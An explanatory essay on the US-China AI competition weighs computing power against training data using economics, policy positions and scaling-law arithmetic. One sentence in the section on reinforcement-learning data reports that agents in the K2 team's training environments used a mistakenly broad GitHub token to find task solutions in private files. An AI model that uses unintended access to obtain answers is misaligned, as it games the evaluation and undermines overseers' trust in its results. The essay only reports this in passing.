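# Computing power and training data in the AI race: one competition or two linked ones

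## What goes into an AI system, and what would make the competition one or two?

Countries that want to lead in artificial intelligence (AI) compete for the ingredients of AI systems, including computing power and data. Computing power, or compute, comes mainly from specialised chips in large data centres. Data is the text, images, recordings and worked examples from which the systems learn. Governments spend money and write rules to secure both, and it is an open question whether they are in one competition or two. If there is only one, a country that wins on chips has more or less won, but if there are two, it can still lose on data. The answer depends on what each ingredient does in making a model and how each changes hands.

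### How developers make a model

Writing in 2020 for CSET (the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre at Georgetown University), Ben Buchanan summarized modern AI in one sentence: "Machine learning systems use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data." He called computing power, algorithms and data the AI triad. The algorithm is the design of the model and the procedure that adjusts it. His example was GPT-3, a text generator from the American company OpenAI. Its engineers gathered almost a trillion words and filtered them to about 540 gigabytes. They designed a model with around 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that hold what a model has learned, and ran it for days on high-performance computers. Another CSET article describes the rivalry between the United States and China in the same three terms.

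Training has since grown into a sequence of stages, and developers seldom publish the details. The K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi is an exception: in November 2026 it released six models together with their data, code and training logs. The team's report, *K2-Horizon* (2026), covers the largest of them stage by stage. This model has 375 billion parameters but uses only about 23 billion for any one token. (A token is a word or a piece of a word, the unit in which developers count text.)

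Pre-training comes first and uses most of the compute. The model receives a passage of text and predicts the next token. The training software compares the prediction with the actual next token, measures the error, called the loss, and adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. The K2 Team repeated this 450,000 times on batches of about 34 million tokens, for a total of 15.1 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics, scientific literature and text in many languages. A common rule of thumb, which Hao and Merrill (2026) use in *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, is six arithmetic operations (FLOP) per parameter per token, so the run took roughly 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about twice as much text, 32 to 33 trillion tokens, for the two models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Pre-training needs a large and varied body of text, and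 the K2 Team's corpus includes about 10 trillion tokens of synthetic data, which is text generated by models. The K2 Team then trained on a further 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material, with more long documents and more records of software agents at work.

After pre-training, a model is good at continuing text but does not reliably do what a user asks. Fine-tuning trains it further on the same prediction task, using examples of the behaviour the developer wants. *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026) describes a set of about 100,000 examples that average 45,000 tokens each, because each one records a whole task from instruction to result. The set totals about 4.5 billion tokens, less than a three-thousandth of what the K2 Team used in pre-training. The K2 Team's own fine-tuning set had 330 billion tokens and came mainly from two Chinese models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash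 and Kimi K3.

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times instead of imitating examples. A program or another model scores each attempt, and the software adjusts the parameters to make the better attempts more likely. *K2-Horizon* describes a version in which "better" means better than the group's average. Each attempt counts for its score minus the group's mean, divided by the spread of the scores. If every attempt in a group gets the same score, the model can learn nothing from the group, so the software discards it. Tasks are therefore useful when the model sometimes solves them and sometimes fails. For its reasoning tasks, the K2 Team first dropped everything the model already solved at least seven times out of eight, then kept the 7,500 hardest of the rest.

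The data for this stage is therefore a set of problems, each with a way to check the answer and often a simulated workplace to solve it in. Engineers have to build these environments carefully. The K2 Team gave its practice environments a GitHub access token that, through an oversight, also opened the team's private files, where agents found the solutions. SemiAnalysis, an industry newsletter, counts more than 35 firms that sell environments and puts the price of a replica website at about $20,000. Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, cite a September 2025 press report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments within a year.

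*The Weakest Link*, a briefing from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), gives rough orders of magnitude for the data a developer needs: trillions of raw tokens for pre-training, millions of curated examples for fine-tuning, and millions of tasks with solutions, or else interactive environments, for reinforcement learning. Published counts for reinforcement learning are lower. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) gives about 120,000 environments for a coding agent, and the K2 Team raised its model's average score on office work from 69 to 80 percent with only 5,600 tasks. With 32 attempts at each task and some 30,000 tokens per attempt, one pass through those 5,600 tasks produces around five billion tokens of transcript, so a small amount of the right data can use a great deal of computing power.

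### Chips, data and methods as goods

Economists ask whether a good is rival, meaning that one person's use leaves less for everyone else, and whether it is excludable, meaning that the owner can keep others out.

A chip performs a fixed number of operations per second, and those used by one person are unavailable to anyone else. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes other features that matter to governments. Officials can count chips and compare their specifications. Large clusters are hard to hide because they use so much electricity, with 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips drawing more than 25 megawatts. A handful of firms dominate chip design, fabrication and the production of the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Chips are also scarce. According to an overview that Epoch AI updated in November 2026, AI chips cost tens of thousands of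 dollars each and demand still exceeds supply. However, while customs officers can count chips being shipped, a foreign company can also rent chips that stay in the country where they are installed. The data centre's owner can cut off such a customer, but only if the owner knows who the customer is.

Unlike computing power, the same data can be used by many firms at once. Jones and Tonetti (2019), in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, contrast data with a kilogram of rice or an hour of an accountant's time, which are gone once somebody has used them. Any number of firms can train on the records of 10,000 cars driving 10,000 miles without using them up. If factories and forklifts worked like that, they write, every car worker could use the whole industry's equipment at the same time. Consistent with this, Oderinwale and Kazlauskas (2025), in *The Economics of AI Training Data*, collected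 public data deals from 2020 to 2025 and found that most licences are non-exclusive, so the seller can also sell the same archive to the buyer's competitor.

The sources disagree about whether owners can keep data to themselves. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* treats data as hard to control, because anyone who has downloaded a copy can pass it on at almost no cost. Jones and Tonetti think that large datasets may be highly excludable, because a company can encrypt them and monitor who has access, and makers of self-driving cars do keep their driving records private. Each view is right about different data. Published text can't be made private again, while a hospital's scans or a factory's sensor logs stay private until somebody sells, leaks or steals them.

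Data also lacks a common unit of value. Chips can be compared by their specifications, but a dataset's value depends on what the buyer already has and wants to do with it. Buyers can't judge a dataset's quality without seeing it, and once they see it they can copy it, a problem Oderinwale and Kazlauskas call the verification paradox. Prices therefore vary widely: $1 to $4 for a minute of video, $5,000 for a book, and more than $250 million over five years for the archives of the publisher News Corp. In practice, data isn't perfectly nonrival either, because datasets go stale and a test set loses its use once its answers have leaked into training text.

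Methods spread most easily, through papers, published code and people. Jones and Tonetti class them as ideas, meaning instructions for making something, and note that engineers take ideas with them when they change jobs. In the 1970s the United States tried to restrict the spread of the RSA encryption algorithm and failed. Companies can slow the spread of methods by publishing less, as OpenAI did between GPT-2 and GPT-4.

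K2-Horizon illustrates how differently the ingredients of an AI system move, since only its chips had to be physically shipped. A team in Abu Dhabi trained it on American Nvidia chips, using a reinforcement learning procedure adapted from one that DeepSeek had published, and fine-tuned it mostly on text from Chinese models.

### Complements and substitutes

Chips and data may differ as goods and still be so closely linked in production that separating them makes no sense. Hao and Merrill use a pizzeria as their example of a firm with several inputs. Economists would call dough and oven time complements, because a second oven is worth little to a cook who has run out of dough. A dough mixer and manual labor are closer to substitutes, since the owner can use less of one by using more of the other.

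The elasticity of substitution, written σ, puts a number on the difference. Fix the output at, say, 200 pizzas a night and ask how many hours of hand-kneading would replace an hour of the mixer. The fewer mixer hours remain, the more kneading it takes to replace each one. Then

σ = (percentage change in the ratio of kneading to mixer hours) ÷ (percentage change in the kneading needed to replace one mixer hour).

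An owner who minimizes costs adjusts her inputs until that rate of replacement matches their relative prices, so σ also predicts how she responds when prices change. Suppose mixer hours become 10 percent more expensive relative to labour. If σ is 0.5, she shifts the ratio towards labour by only about 5 percent, and the mixer takes up a larger share of her spending. Inputs with σ below 1 are called complements. If σ is above 1, she shifts away from the mixer faster than its price rises, and its share of her spending shrinks. If σ is 0, the recipe is fixed and no amount of one input can replace any of the other.

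There is no settled value of σ for compute and data. Hao and Merrill derive a σ of about 0.76 from a well-known scaling law, a fitted formula that predicts loss from model size and amount of data. But their figure is for model size and data, and model size is not the same as compute, because training on a larger dataset also takes more compute. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas see compute and data as both complements and substitutes, since the most capable models need huge amounts of each, yet firms can to some extent use compute to generate data they lack.

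People in the industry tend to stress that computing power and data complement each other. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* estimates that 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each, at $15 per million tokens, cost $480 per task in a single training run, and $2,400 if developers reuse the task five times. A developer who spends that much running a task should not economise on its quality. Mechanize sells such tasks, and its figures are at the high end. The same calculation for K2-Horizon's office tasks, with 32 attempts of about 36,000 tokens, gives around $17. The argument still holds at that cost, but it is much weaker. ARI applies similar reasoning to whole countries, arguing that an AI system is only as strong as its weakest input, and lists energy and talent alongside chips and data.

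Countries can compete for computing power and data separately even though AI systems need both. If every model requires fixed amounts of each, a country with chips for ten models and data for five can make five models, and so can a country with chips for five and data for ten. The first gains nothing from more chips and should seek data, while the second should seek chips. They need the same two inputs but are competing for different ones, perhaps against different opponents and under different laws. Because the inputs are complements, the value of gaining more of one depends on how much of the other a country has. This does not determine whether the same country will lead in both, or whether the same measures can help it do so.

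### Three tests

Settling the matter takes more specific questions.

| Test | Question | A yes means | A no means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution | Can plenty of one input offset a shortage of the other? | Only the combined total counts, which points to one competition | A country has to secure each input in its own right |
| Transfer | Does a lead in one produce a lead in the other? | The winner on one input tends to win on both, which points to one competition | Different countries can lead, which points to two |
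| Control | Do the same policy tools reach both? | One policy can cover both inputs | Each input needs a policy of its own, which points to two |

Developers with spare chips can use them to generate training text, as the K2 Team did. Extra text cannot replace chips, but good data can, at best, reduce the amount of computation a developer needs.

A lead in computing power could produce a lead in data. Jones and Tonetti describe how a product with more users collects more data, which its maker uses to improve the product. A country with the chips to serve a billion users could gather data this way that nobody else has. But data is nonrival, meaning many people can use it at once, so a lead in data, unlike a lead in chips, can be lost through copying. It lasts only as long as rivals cannot buy, copy or scrape the same material.

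The control test depends on the physical differences between chips and data. In October 2022, the United States prohibited the sale to Chinese organisations of the chips most relevant to AI. This was an export control, a legal rule that forbids or licenses transfers to named countries or buyers. Such a rule works well on an object that only a few firms make and that has to be shipped. It works less well on a file, and hardly at all on a file that is already public.

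The tests can also give conflicting results. Chips and data might be poor substitutes and respond to different policy tools, while a lead in one still helps produce a lead in the other. There would then be two linked competitions. Results may also vary by type of data. Web text, which almost anyone can collect, could pass a test that the private records of a factory or an army fail.

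## Who says there is one competition, and who says there are two?

Expert opinion on which input matters most has reversed once. In 2018 a bestselling book predicted that China would win because it had more data. Four years later the United States restricted chip sales to China, on the view that computing power was the input to limit. Today's positions grew out of that reversal, and few people who hold them count exactly one competition or exactly two.

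### The forecast that data would decide

The book was *AI Superpowers* by Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google China whose venture capital firm invests almost entirely in Chinese companies. Lee accepted that deep learning, the training of large neural networks that underlies modern AI, needs computing power, talent and data, but he ranked data first. He explained why in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Artificial Intelligence Race and the New World Order*, a public interview from shortly after the book came out. With one premise added from the book, his argument runs:

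1. The big discovery is behind us. In 62 years AI research had produced one real breakthrough, deep learning, and Lee did not count on another soon. What remained was to apply it, field by field.
2. Applying it takes competent engineers more than great scientists. Past a certain level, extra talent adds little, and an average engineer with far more data beats a leading expert with less.
3. Computing power is not scarce. Coyne (2020), in *China’s oceans of everyday data*, summarizes the book as treating powerful computing as ubiquitous, with much of it built in Chinese factories.
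4. China has about ten times as much data. Its internet companies had three to four times as many users, and each user did three to four times as much by phone, from hiring bicycles to paying taxes.

If this is true, the country with the most users builds the best AI. Lee compared data to oil and China to Saudi Arabia. He thought China could pull ahead in as few as two years, according to NYU Tandon's *Why China could win the ‘AI superpowers’ war against the US*, while Fortune (2018) gave his book's timeframe as a decade.

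Lee had said he might well be wrong about breakthroughs, and that the United States would probably lead if another one came. That is roughly what happened when GPT-3 appeared in 2020. It learned from text, much of which firms in any country can collect. Lee had been describing systems with one job and a measurable target, such as choosing adverts or approving loans. Records of payments and bicycle rides are ideal for those systems but much less useful for a model that learns by predicting the next word. So even if China did have ten times as much data, most of the extra data was poorly suited to training language models.

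In January 2025 Arun Sundararajan, a business professor at New York University, told The Wire China (2025) that the prediction seemed premature, although the ten-year version runs until 2028. VentureBeat's *Kai-Fu Lee's brutal assessment* reports that in October 2025 Lee himself expected China to dominate consumer apps and robot manufacturing, and the United States to keep its lead in business use and frontier research.

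### The case for computing power

Ben Buchanan, who wrote about the AI triad for CSET, challenged the assumption that computing power was plentiful. In *The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong* (*Foreign Affairs*, summer 2020), he complained that policymakers worried about data and treated chips as a boring commodity. OpenAI estimated that the computing power used by the top AI projects had grown 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. GPT-3 needed the equivalent of 3,640 quadrillion calculations per second for a day, or about 3 × 10²³ operations, and Buchanan wrote that its data and algorithm would have been useless without that computing power.

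Buchanan called data and algorithms critical and said that China did well in both, but he was interested in chips as a source of leverage. American companies dominated chip design software, and the leading factories were in the United States, South Korea and Taiwan. Japan, the Netherlands and the United States supplied more than 90 percent of the manufacturing equipment. China imported 84 percent of its chips. Buchanan was therefore asking which input a government can withhold, which is a somewhat different question from Lee's about which input improves an AI system most.

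Buchanan also saw that his proposal to keep Western chips out of China would protect Chinese chipmakers from competition and could help them in the long run. He thought controls on chipmaking machines were more promising, because China was less likely to develop the machines on its own. In 2021 he joined the White House, where he worked on the chip controls of October 2022.

The fullest current statement of the compute view is *2028* (2026), a policy paper from Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models. Anthropic argues that most of the historical gains in AI capability came from using more compute, and that developers need chips to serve their customers as well as to train models. In its view, China has excellent researchers, cheap energy and plenty of data, but lacks chips. Better algorithms multiply what chips can do but can't replace them, and finding better algorithms takes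 experiments that also use chips. It expects this link between compute and algorithms to strengthen as models do more of the research, so that a lead in compute becomes a lead in algorithms and then a durable lead in AI.

Anthropic writes that talent, data and algorithms are each "irrelevant if the compute is insufficient". That is true, but chips are also irrelevant to a developer with nothing to train on. The argument is therefore a reason to single out compute only where compute is what runs short.

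For China that seems a fair description. Chris McGuire, a former US official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, reached it by elimination in December 2025, the day after the Trump administration announced that it would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China. In the council's *The Future of U.S. Chip Controls in the Global Tech Race*, he compared the two countries on data, talent, algorithms, electricity and applications, and judged that China was level or ahead on each. That left hardware as the one big American advantage. This is a good reason for the United States to guard its lead in chips, but it doesn't show that more chips are what the country most needs.

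The claim that algorithms are a multiplier and "not a substitute" also needs support. Suppose a lab's effective compute is

E = A × C,

where C is the amount of computation its chips perform and A is the efficiency of its methods. A lab with a tenth of the chips then catches up if its methods are ten times as efficient. In a formula like this the elasticity of substitution between methods and chips is exactly 1, on the border between complements and substitutes. Multiplication alone doesn't protect the leader. Anthropic needs the further claim that the lab with more chips finds better methods sooner and keeps them to itself.

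More chips do allow more experiments, but it is harder to keep the results from competitors. The evidence comes from Anthropic, which accuses Chinese labs of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to distill American models, meaning to train their own models on the American models' outputs. Distillation can turn an American lead in compute into Chinese training data. Anthropic argues that it also requires a minimum of compute, so tighter chip controls would hamper it too.

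Anthropic has a financial stake in this argument. It competes with Chinese developers and hopes they will win market share only in a narrow group of autocracies. It asks Congress and the administration to tighten controls on the chips its competitors use, and suggests a law clarifying that distillation attacks are illegal. Its stake doesn't make the argument wrong, and Buchanan made the core of the same argument from a university research centre. But the forecast of a possible lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 comes from a company that would profit from the policies it recommends.

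### As strong as the weakest input

ARI and Anthropic share more than their conclusions suggest. Read literally, ARI's weakest-input rule means

capability = min(compute, energy, data, talent),

and Anthropic's remark about insufficient compute fits the same formula. Take some invented scores out of ten. The United States has 9 for compute, 5 for energy, 6 for data and 8 for talent, while China has 3, 9, 8 and 8. China's capability is 3, and only more chips can raise it. America's is 5, and more chips would add nothing until it had more electricity. With these numbers Anthropic is right about China and ARI is right about the United States.

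ARI is concerned with the American side. It thinks China may have the advantage in energy, data and talent, though it admits there is little reliable information. It proposes a different remedy for each: faster permits for power lines and data centres, data-sharing agreements with friendly countries, and easier visas for researchers. Chip controls help with none of these. ARI's closest equivalent to a chip control for data is a proposal to tighten limits on sensitive datasets going to China.

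ARI expects China to produce more raw pre-training data domestically, from its more than one billion internet users. It thinks American firms have the edge in international corporate data, such as private code and financial transactions, which helps with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. If ARI is right, neither country leads in data as a whole, and there are more than two competitions because data itself involves more than one.

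A strict minimum is too rigid, though, because it rules out substituting one input for another, and developers such as the K2 Team already use compute to produce training text. One input can also attract another. ARI itself lists access to advanced computing among the reasons researchers choose the United States, so a country that lost its lead in chips might also lose some of its talent.

### Several races at once

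Other analysts divide the competition by goal instead of by input. One is Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026), his testimony to a committee of the House of Representatives, he concedes that the United States would have the decisive advantage if the competition depended only on compute and the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of intellectual work. Four American companies plan to spend $650 billion in 2026, while Alibaba, one of China's largest AI developers, plans to spend a little over $53 billion across three years.

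But Chan says Chinese policymakers mostly want a general-purpose technology for factories, hospitals, laboratories and government offices. He describes three races that China is running to get it.

- **Efficiency.** Chinese labs try to get more from limited hardware. They build models that use only some of their parameters for each token, and store numbers at lower precision.
- **Adoption.** Many Chinese firms publish their models' parameters so that anyone can run and adapt them. On Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads.
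- **Physical integration.** China puts AI into cars, drones and robots, where its manufacturers and their suppliers are strong.

Chan had made the same case the month before in Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, which attributes China's choices to constraints on its industry as well as to government priorities. Chan says that Chinese labs work so much on efficiency largely because they can't get enough chips. If so, the efficiency race is hardly separate from the competition in compute, because it is a way to compete with fewer chips.

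Adoption is harder to classify. More users can mean more data, as Jones and Tonetti describe, but a company that runs a downloaded Chinese model on its own servers need not send any data back to the developer. A large lead in downloads could therefore bring China influence and goodwill without much data. Physical integration is the best candidate for a separate competition over data, because a factory or a fleet of cars produces recordings that nobody can scrape from the web.

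Several American analysts now divide the competition in a similar way, though they disagree on the number of races. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, list at least five, including one to bring AI into national security organisations and one to bring it into the economy. At the Council on Foreign Relations briefing, McGuire's colleague Jessica Brandt named three: reaching the frontier, military and intelligence use, and use across the economy.

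Buchanan has also moved in this direction. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview from late 2025, he says that he was right to shift attention from data to computing power and that scaling laws have held up for the five years since. Yet he now sees three competitions with China: to build the best models, to spread them around the world, and to use them for national security. Compute helps most with building the models. He says a lead in compute "buys us time", but a country that wastes the time gets no credit for the lead. His example is the tank, which the British and French invented in the First World War and the Germans used to overrun Europe in the Second.

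None of these lists fully settles whether compute and data are one competition or two, since every race on them uses both. They do show that a country can have the most chips and still lose something it cares about. They are also consistent with an overall rivalry. In the July 2026 podcast *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI*, Chan speaks of a single race between the United States and China over who will shape the technology.

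### Who gains from calling it a race?

The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of large technology companies, distrusts the word "race". In 2023 it documented how companies and their allies had used competition with China to argue against antitrust enforcement and privacy law, and in favour of public money for AI. At a congressional hearing in 2018, a journalist photographed Mark Zuckerberg's notes, which included the argument that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. In 2021 twelve former national security officials made a similar argument against antitrust bills in a letter. Politico found that all twelve had ties to organisations funded by or linked to big technology companies.

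Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how Palantir and Scale AI, which both sell to the military, cited China while pressing for a bigger Pentagon AI budget. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and both companies won contracts.

Companies invoke the supposed race for data in debates over privacy. If Chinese firms can use any personal data they like, American privacy rules look like a handicap. AI Now answers that China has a growing body of data protection laws, though it makes no claim about how well officials enforce those laws. Lee said in his 2018 interview that China already treated the sale of personal data as a crime.

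This is a good answer to anyone who argues that America must loosen its privacy rules because China has none. But it doesn't address the claims about production, because who profits from those claims doesn't affect whether data can make up for missing chips or whether a lead in compute grows. The race argument hasn't always served industry, either. Officials used it to justify the 2022 controls, which kept Nvidia from selling its best chips in a market where, by Chan's figures, it had a share of at least 90 percent. Companies and officials have also used it to argue for selling chips to China. When the Trump administration relaxed the policy in December 2025, the administration's defenders said that wider use of American chips would help the United States win, while Rush Doshi of the Council on Foreign Relations attributed the decision largely to lobbying.

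### What each position predicts

None of these authors explicitly applies the tests of substitution, transfer and control, so some of the entries below are inferences from their premises.

| Position | Can one input offset a shortage of the other? | Does a lead in one bring a lead in the other? | Do the same policy tools reach both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee, 2018 | Hardly matters, because chips are plentiful | No need: more data wins without a lead in chips | No: the home market supplies the data, and chips are on sale to everyone |
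| Buchanan, 2020 | No: data means little without compute | Not claimed | No: a few countries can withhold chips, but not data |
| Anthropic | No: plentiful data and talent can't make up for missing chips | Yes, from compute to algorithms to better models; it says little about data | Partly: chip controls also hamper distillation, but distillation needs rules of its own |
| ARI | No: the weakest input sets the limit | Only a little: chips attract talent, but China can still lead in energy and data | No: each input needs its own policy |
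| Chan | Partly: efficient methods make up for some missing chips | No: a lead in compute doesn't settle adoption or robotics | No: chip controls slow Chinese labs but are only a partial solution |

AI Now has no row in the table because it makes no claim about how computing power and data combine. It would predict that companies will cite a shortage of either when they want subsidies or lighter rules.

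Anthropic's row is unusual. Anthropic firmly rejects substitution between the inputs, which would normally mean that a country has to secure each one separately. It still speaks of a race for compute because it takes China's supply of data as given and expects a lead in compute to compound. If good data became scarce, for instance because the most useful kind came from factories or hospitals that don't share it, Anthropic's reasoning about insufficient inputs would apply to data too.

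Events could also prove some of these people wrong. Anthropic's view would be hard to defend if Chinese labs kept pace for years on far fewer chips, without smuggled hardware, rented foreign data centres or distilled outputs. If American labs kept pulling ahead, ARI would have to explain how they did so with what it considers inferior supplies of energy and data. Chan's view would be weaker if the United States turned its lead in frontier models into the most users and the best robots.

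## Can more computing power make up for less data?

More computing power can make up for less data, up to a point. A developer with spare chips can make up for losing half of its pre-training text with fairly little extra computing power, at least during training. With less than about an eighth of the text, no amount of computing power would be enough, according to the standard formula. Training on the same text several times moves that limit, though researchers disagree about how far. These findings apply to text that people wrote, not to synthetic text or reinforcement learning.

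### The scaling law

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained more than 400 language models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens each. Their paper, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, describes the final loss of all these models with one formula:

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, each read once, and L is the loss on text outside the training set. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) explains the three terms. E is the loss that no model can get below, because earlier words rarely determine the next one completely. A/Nᵃ is the loss added when a model is too small to hold all the patterns in language. B/Dᵇ is the loss added when it has read too little text. Researchers find E, A, B and the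 exponents a and b by fitting the formula to real training runs. With exponents a little above one third, doubling the number of parameters cuts the second term by about 21 percent, and doubling the amount of text cuts the third by about 22 percent.

A bigger model does nothing to the third term, however, and this is what limits substitution.

As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the correction. With a fixed amount of compute, a developer can therefore train a bigger model only by using less text. Hoffmann's team found that the best mix is about 20 tokens per parameter, and that model size and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion as the compute budget grows.

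The constants in the formula published by Hoffmann's team were slightly wrong. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered the results of about 240 runs from the colours of the dots in a published chart and refitted the formula. The original fitting software had stopped too early, and its constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although Hoffmann's team had used 20 for its own best model, Chinchilla. The new constants give about 20. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also confirms the original advice.

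### Half the text, a quarter, an eighth

The elasticity of 0.76 mentioned earlier comes from this formula. Hao and Merrill define a model's quality as 1/(L − E), then ask how many extra tokens replace a lost parameter at equal quality. When both exponents equal a, the elasticity is 1/(1 + a). Using the average of Hoffmann's exponents, 0.312, they get 0.76.

A government that restricts chips needs the exchange rate between compute and tokens instead. An example shows the difference. With the constants of Besiroglu and colleagues, the law is

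L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658.

Training a model of 500 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter, takes 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The size term is 0.041 and the data term is 0.037, so the loss is 0.078 above the floor.

With half the text, the data term rises to 0.047, so the size term has to fall to 0.031 to keep the loss the same. That takes a model 2.3 times as large, or about 1.2 trillion parameters. Because this model trains on half as many tokens, it needs only 1.2 times the compute.

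With a quarter of the text, the data term is 0.061. To match the original loss, the model has to be nearly 13 times as large, and training takes 3.2 times the compute. At 1.28 trillion tokens, slightly more than an eighth of the original text, the data term alone reaches 0.078. Only an infinitely large model could then match the original loss, and with any less text, no model could.

The larger model also takes more compute to run. Hao and Merrill put the compute for running a model at two operations per parameter per token, so a model 13 times as large needs 13 times the compute for each token. The last column of the table shows the total compute for training each model and then processing 30 trillion tokens for users. At that volume, running the original model takes exactly as much compute as training it did.

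| Fresh text | Parameters needed for the same loss | Training compute | Compute per token in use | Training plus use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 trillion tokens | 0.3 trillion | 1.2 times | 0.6 times | 0.9 times |
| 10 trillion | 0.5 trillion | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 trillion | 1.2 trillion | 1.2 times | 2.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 2.5 trillion | 6.4 trillion | 3.2 times | 12.8 times | 8 times |
| 1.25 trillion | no model is large enough | – | – | – |

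So a shortage of text mostly hurts the developer after training. In the first row, by contrast, a developer with twice the text can build a model 40 percent smaller, which takes slightly more compute to train but much less to run. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) notes that this is why developers rarely train the models they deploy at the compute-optimal ratio. Plenty of text therefore helps a country short of chips, because the same chips can serve more users. Anthropic argues that developers need chips to serve customers as well as to train models, which is partly a reason to value data too.

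The same calculation gives an elasticity between training compute and data. It is zero at the compute-optimal mix, about 0.4 with half the text and 0.6 with a quarter, and it never exceeds 0.74. Compute and data are thus stronger complements than the figure of 0.76 suggests. This is consistent with how little extra compute it takes to replace half the text, because elasticity describes how fast the exchange rate worsens, and that rate is so favorable at the optimal mix that a developer can give up a little text for almost no extra compute. The first halving of the text requires 17 percent more training compute, the second multiplies the compute needed by 2.7, and no amount of compute can make up for the third.

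### How far to trust the example

The figures for half the text are much more reliable than those for a quarter. With Hoffmann's original constants, training on half the text would take 2.3 times the compute, and training on a quarter would take more than 200 times. There are good reasons to prefer the corrected constants, but the difference between the two sets of results shows how sensitive the estimate is to small changes in the exponents. The example also extrapolates far beyond the training runs used to fit the formula, in which the largest model had about 16 billion parameters.

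The quarter-text model would have only 0.39 tokens per parameter. Besiroglu and colleagues excluded five runs with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter from their main fit because the losses in those runs were much higher than the formula predicts, and nobody knows why. If the quarter-text model's loss were also much higher than predicted, 3.2 times the compute would not be enough.

In *Skaling* (2026), Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues at Meta report a related problem with Hoffmann's formula, which adds the effects of model size and data as if they were independent. Across hundreds of runs, the formula works well when the two are in balance but is off by several percent when a model is very large or very small for its data. In the example, everything above the floor amounts to only 4 percent of the loss, so an error of that size could be as large as the whole effect.

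The Meta team's remedy is to raise the sum of the two terms to a power, which it fits to the data:

L = E + (A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ)ᵏ

Fitting the power k affects which combinations of size and data are equally good only by changing the exponents inside the bracket. By Hao and Merrill's rule, the new exponents give an elasticity of about 0.74 on one set of runs and 0.60 on the other, compared with 0.80 and 0.75 for Hoffmann's form. The better-fitting formula therefore implies that data is harder to replace. The team got a much smaller correction on Hoffmann's own measurements, so the correction may depend on the text and the type of model.

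### Reading the same text again

So far, the model has trained on each token once. A developer short of text can also train on it twice, and two passes over 5 trillion tokens take the same compute as one pass over 10 trillion. The model doesn't have to be larger, so it costs no more to run. The remaining question is how much the second pass improves the model.

Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues gave the first widely used answer in 2023. They replaced D in Hoffmann's formula with an effective amount of text:

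effective text = U × (1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*)))

Here U is the number of different tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and R* is a constant that sets how quickly repetition loses its value. When Lovelace and colleagues fitted this formula to their own runs, R* was 7.75. With that value, a second pass is worth 94 percent as much as the same amount of new text, and four passes are worth as much as three and a half times the original amount of text, all of it new. However many passes are made, the total can't exceed 8.75 times the original amount. Muennighoff's team concluded that up to four passes are almost as good as new text, and many developers adopted this as a rule of thumb.

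If the rule held for large models, having only a quarter of the text would be a small disadvantage. Four passes over 2.5 trillion tokens would be equivalent to training on 8.7 trillion fresh ones, so the developer would hardly need a bigger model.

Lovelace and colleagues found that the rule leaves out overfitting. A model that sees the same text too often starts to memorize it, and its predictions on other text get worse. In Muennighoff's formula, an extra pass can become useless but never harmful. To measure the harm, Lovelace's team trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters, on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens, with up to 16 passes. They fitted Hoffmann's law to the single-pass runs, then used it to predict the loss of the other runs as if none of the text were repeated. They counted the amount by which the actual loss exceeded the prediction as the damage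 from repetition.

The damage grew faster than the number of passes, roughly as the number of repeats to the power 1.7. It was also worse for larger models and smaller collections of text. The simplest version of their law adds a penalty to Hoffmann's formula:

penalty = P × R × N/U

With this one extra constant, P, the formula accounts for 95 percent of the variation among the runs with repeated text, compared with 58 percent for Muennighoff's formula. In this formula, repeated text still helps the model, but each pass also adds to a penalty that eventually outweighs the benefit.

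The team then used each formula to plan a training run and carried out the plans. For 500 million tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, Hoffmann's law recommends a model of 700 million parameters and 10 passes over the data. Muennighoff's recommends 950 million parameters and 7 passes, and Lovelace's recommends 2.2 billion and 3. Lovelace's plan did best, with a perplexity (another measure of prediction error, where lower is better) of 17.7, against 19.3 and 20.4 for the other two. Muennighoff's team had advised smaller models and more passes. Lovelace and colleagues traced the disagreement to constants borrowed from Hoffmann's runs. When they fitted the same formula to Muennighoff's own runs, it gave the opposite advice.

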